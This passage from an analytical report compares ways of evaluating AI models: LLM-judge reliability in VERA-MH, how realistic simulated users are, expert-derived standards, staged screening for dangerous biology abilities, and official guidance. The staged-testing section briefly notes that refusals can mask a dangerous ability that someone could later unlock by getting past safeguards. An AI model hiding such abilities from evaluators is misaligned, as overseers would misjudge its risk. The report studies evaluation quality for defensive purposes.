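The clinicians at Spring Health agreed with each other far more than the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did. Breaking the rubric into specific items probably helped, but the clinicians also trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations, and worked for the same company, so outside clinicians might agree less. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One serious failure decides the rating, so two clinicians who differ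 on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

The judge's errors are more worrying than its overall agreement suggests. It missed 15 to 23 percent of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used as judge. As a judge, GPT-4o was too severe as often as it was too lenient overall, but it was more often too lenient on whether chatbots asked about risk and respected their limits. Agreement also varied with the chatbot, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. These figures are rough because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but they are a reason to recheck the judge whenever a chatbot with a new style appears.

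The judge's flags would also be less reliable in ordinary use, where dangerous replies are rarer. In the study, clinicians gave the most harmful rating about 24 percent of the time. The judge caught about 80 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the others, so roughly 80 percent of its flags were right. If 1 percent of ratings in ordinary use deserved a flag, the same error rates would produce 80 correct flags and 594 false ones in 10,000 ratings. About 12 percent of the flags would be right, and clinicians would have to review all of them to find the correct ones.

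### Do the simulated users resemble real ones?

Good agreement on the scoring does not show whether real people talk to chatbots the way the simulated users do. Bentley and colleagues asked the clinicians to rate the simulated users for realism from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. Clinicians complained that the simulated users repeated themselves, which the developers have since tried to fix.

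The simulated users also often failed to follow their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72 percent of the time, and when the ratings differed, they were usually lower. Ratings of how openly the users disclosed their thoughts matched only 37 percent of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. A person who only hints at suicidal thoughts is the hardest test of a chatbot, so if the simulated users speak more plainly than real ones, a chatbot will look better at noticing risk than it is.

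Belli and colleagues warn against relying too much on the realism ratings, because clinicians, who know how people talk in therapy, may not know how they talk to a chatbot. The personas also mostly reflect people in the United States, and the evaluation is only in English. A better check would compare simulated conversations with real ones from people at similar risk. VERA-MH can already score existing conversations, so a company with permission to use its records could test whether a chatbot fails as often and in the same ways with real users as with simulated ones.

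Until someone does this, a good VERA-MH result supports the claim that a chatbot responds well to these simulated users. A bad result is stronger evidence, because a chatbot that misses an explicit statement of risk from a simulated user will probably miss some from real people. Bentley and colleagues say that VERA-MH is not a comprehensive certificate of safety. They also validated an older version with ten personas and shorter conversations, so the 0.81 may not apply to the current one.

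### Two tests for an automated judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, set minimum scores for both agreement between experts and the AI judge's accuracy. Their company, Forum AI, interviews senior experts and turns their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then apply the standards independently. If their agreement (alpha) is below 0.67, the company revises the standards. Once the experts agree well enough, the standards stay fixed and engineers adjust only the AI judge, which must reach an F1 score above 0.70 on answers they did not use to develop it.

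Testing the experts first prevents a developer from tuning a judge to match scores that experts cannot reproduce. Keeping the standards fixed also stops the developer from raising agreement by removing whatever the judge handles poorly.

Goldfarb and colleagues tried the procedure on AI answers about the news.

| What the experts and the judge assessed | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge's agreement with the final expert label (F1) |
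|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political bias | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts fell just short of the minimum on political bias, so under the company's rule that standard needs more work, regardless of how well the judge did. The results for state control and neutrality are also less certain than they look, because their 95 percent intervals begin at 0.52 and 0.60, and the true agreement could be below 0.67.

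The judge was much less accurate about whole answers than about single sources. Its overall source-quality scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores and were off by an average of 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. A customer choosing a model cares about whole answers, and a judge can pass the F1 test but still be too inaccurate to support claims about them.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two that AI coding agents had designed without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge was much better at identifying bad sources, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision. The comparison shows that expert input was valuable, but not whether the interviews contributed more than a few hundred labelled examples would have. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the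 answer.

This approach has a high fixed cost. The company spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across several fields, and each new field needs its own experts and standards. The company also keeps its test questions secret and plans to replace about a third of them over time, which adds to the cost.

### Keeping experts involved in every evaluation

In high-stakes fields, an evaluator may want experts to approve each evaluation as well as its original design. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose that experts approve a map of the subject, the definition of acceptable behaviour and the test plan before the test. Afterwards, the experts assess whether the evidence was sufficient and sign off on the report. Software can handle much of the work in between, including checking how much of the map the test covered.

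For a chatbot that gives advice during a measles outbreak, the requirement "must not increase transmission risk" is too vague to score. Experts would break it into criteria, such as whether the chatbot asks about vaccination when the user has not mentioned it, and give more weight to failures with worse consequences. This should make gaps in coverage easier to find than an average score does. Hollek and colleagues have only proposed this method, and would still need to show that different experts choose similar criteria and weights.

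### Cheap tests first, expert tests later

Evaluators can save expert time by testing for dangerous abilities in stages. To find out whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, they could start with automated questions about laboratory work. Experts would then examine only the models that scored above a threshold, questioning them at length and trying to get dangerous help from them. Models that still caused concern would go on to a trial with people, like the one by Hong and colleagues.

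Low-cost questions provide better evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A model that knows almost nothing about laboratory work probably cannot guide a beginner through it, but a knowledgeable model may also fail to help if the beginner asks the wrong questions or cannot carry out the steps.

Suppose that 10 percent of new models could actually give dangerous help, and that 95 percent of those pass the written test. How much an evaluator can learn from the result depends on how many of the other models also pass.

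| Share of models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the top row, a model that fails the test almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that passes is still unlikely to have it. In the bottom row, the test provides no information because nearly every model passes, whether or not it could help anyone in practice. Written biology tests were already moving towards the bottom-row situation before the trial by Hong and colleagues.

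A cheap screening test saves little once most models pass it. If the cheap test costs c per model, the expert stage costs e for each model that passes, and a share p of models pass, the average cost per model is c + p·e. With c at $500 and e at $100,000, testing costs $10,500 per model when 10 percent pass and $95,500 when 95 percent do. A developer could raise the threshold so that fewer models pass, but the models that fail would not necessarily be safe. It would have to write harder questions that test something a model needs in order to give dangerous help. Otherwise, it must either pay for expert tests of each new model or apply safeguards as if the model had the dangerous ability.

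A low score also rules out an ability only if the evaluator has tried hard to bring it out. Poor instructions can hide what a model can do. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and accuracy raised its win rate by 5 points. The choice of harness had a much larger effect for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Refusals can also hide an ability, because a model that declines to answer dangerous questions may score as badly as one that does not know the answers. Someone who got past the safeguards could then use an ability that the test had missed.

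### Official guidance

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice on many of these problems. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following NIST, it recommends that evaluators make results comparable between models, keep test conditions close to real use, and balance thoroughness against cost.

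The network warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. It therefore wants them to define what they intend to measure, then decide explicitly whether to automate the scoring. If they automate it, they should compare the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. They can also use several judges, or correct the average score with prediction-powered inference. The network considers automated tests especially useful as a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review.

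The network suggests dividing the tasks into separate sets so that evaluators can bring out a model's abilities without tuning it to the test. Evaluators would explore with two to five tasks, use 70 to 80 percent to improve their instructions and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test. This keeps the tasks used for tuning out of the final result but makes that result less precise. With 220 tasks, as in the public part of GDPval, the final test would have about 55. The standard error for a model that passes half of them would be 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the full set. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks should probably keep a larger share for the final test.

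The guidance does not cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, expert assessment, trials with people, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement for checking a judge, so two evaluators could both follow it and have very different evidence. The network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first.

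### Choosing a design

The table compares the designs. The costs are for testing one more model.

| Design | Marginal cost | Evidence of validity | How far the result generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | About $590 for scoring, at illustrative prices | The judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, on 34 general criteria | Many languages and specialties, but only prewritten conversations |
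| GDPval with professionals | About $170,000 for comparisons | Direct comparison by people in the same occupation, who agree 71% of the time | Self-contained computer work across 44 occupations |
| GDPval with automated grader | Model calls only | 66% agreement with professionals, and less for capable OpenAI models | The same work, except for tasks that the grader cannot handle |
| VERA-MH | About $220 | The judge agrees with clinicians from one company, on an older version | Simulated English-speaking users, with unproven resemblance to real ones |
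| Forum AI's news judge | Model calls only | Separate tests of the experts and the judge, with weak results for whole answers | News questions only |
| Staged testing | Low if the model fails the screen, high if it passes | Depends on whether the screen tests something the ability requires | Good for ruling out an ability, weaker for showing real-world effects |

A developer that tests every new version of a chatbot needs an evaluation as cheap as HealthBench or VERA-MH. Comparing the model directly with professionals costs much more, but it is worth the money to support a public claim that the model matches them, and the developer would need to do it only for major releases. The developer could also use those comparisons to check the automated grader it relies on between major releases.

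These marginal costs leave out the cost of checking that an automated judge is still reliable. Belli and colleagues point out that companies can change the models behind both the simulated users and the judge without notice. At $100 an hour and 20 minutes per conversation, repeating the clinicians' ratings from the validation of VERA-MH would cost about $9,000, or as much as 40 runs of the evaluation. A developer that repeated the check after every major change to the judge or the chatbot might spend more on clinicians than on the automated tests.
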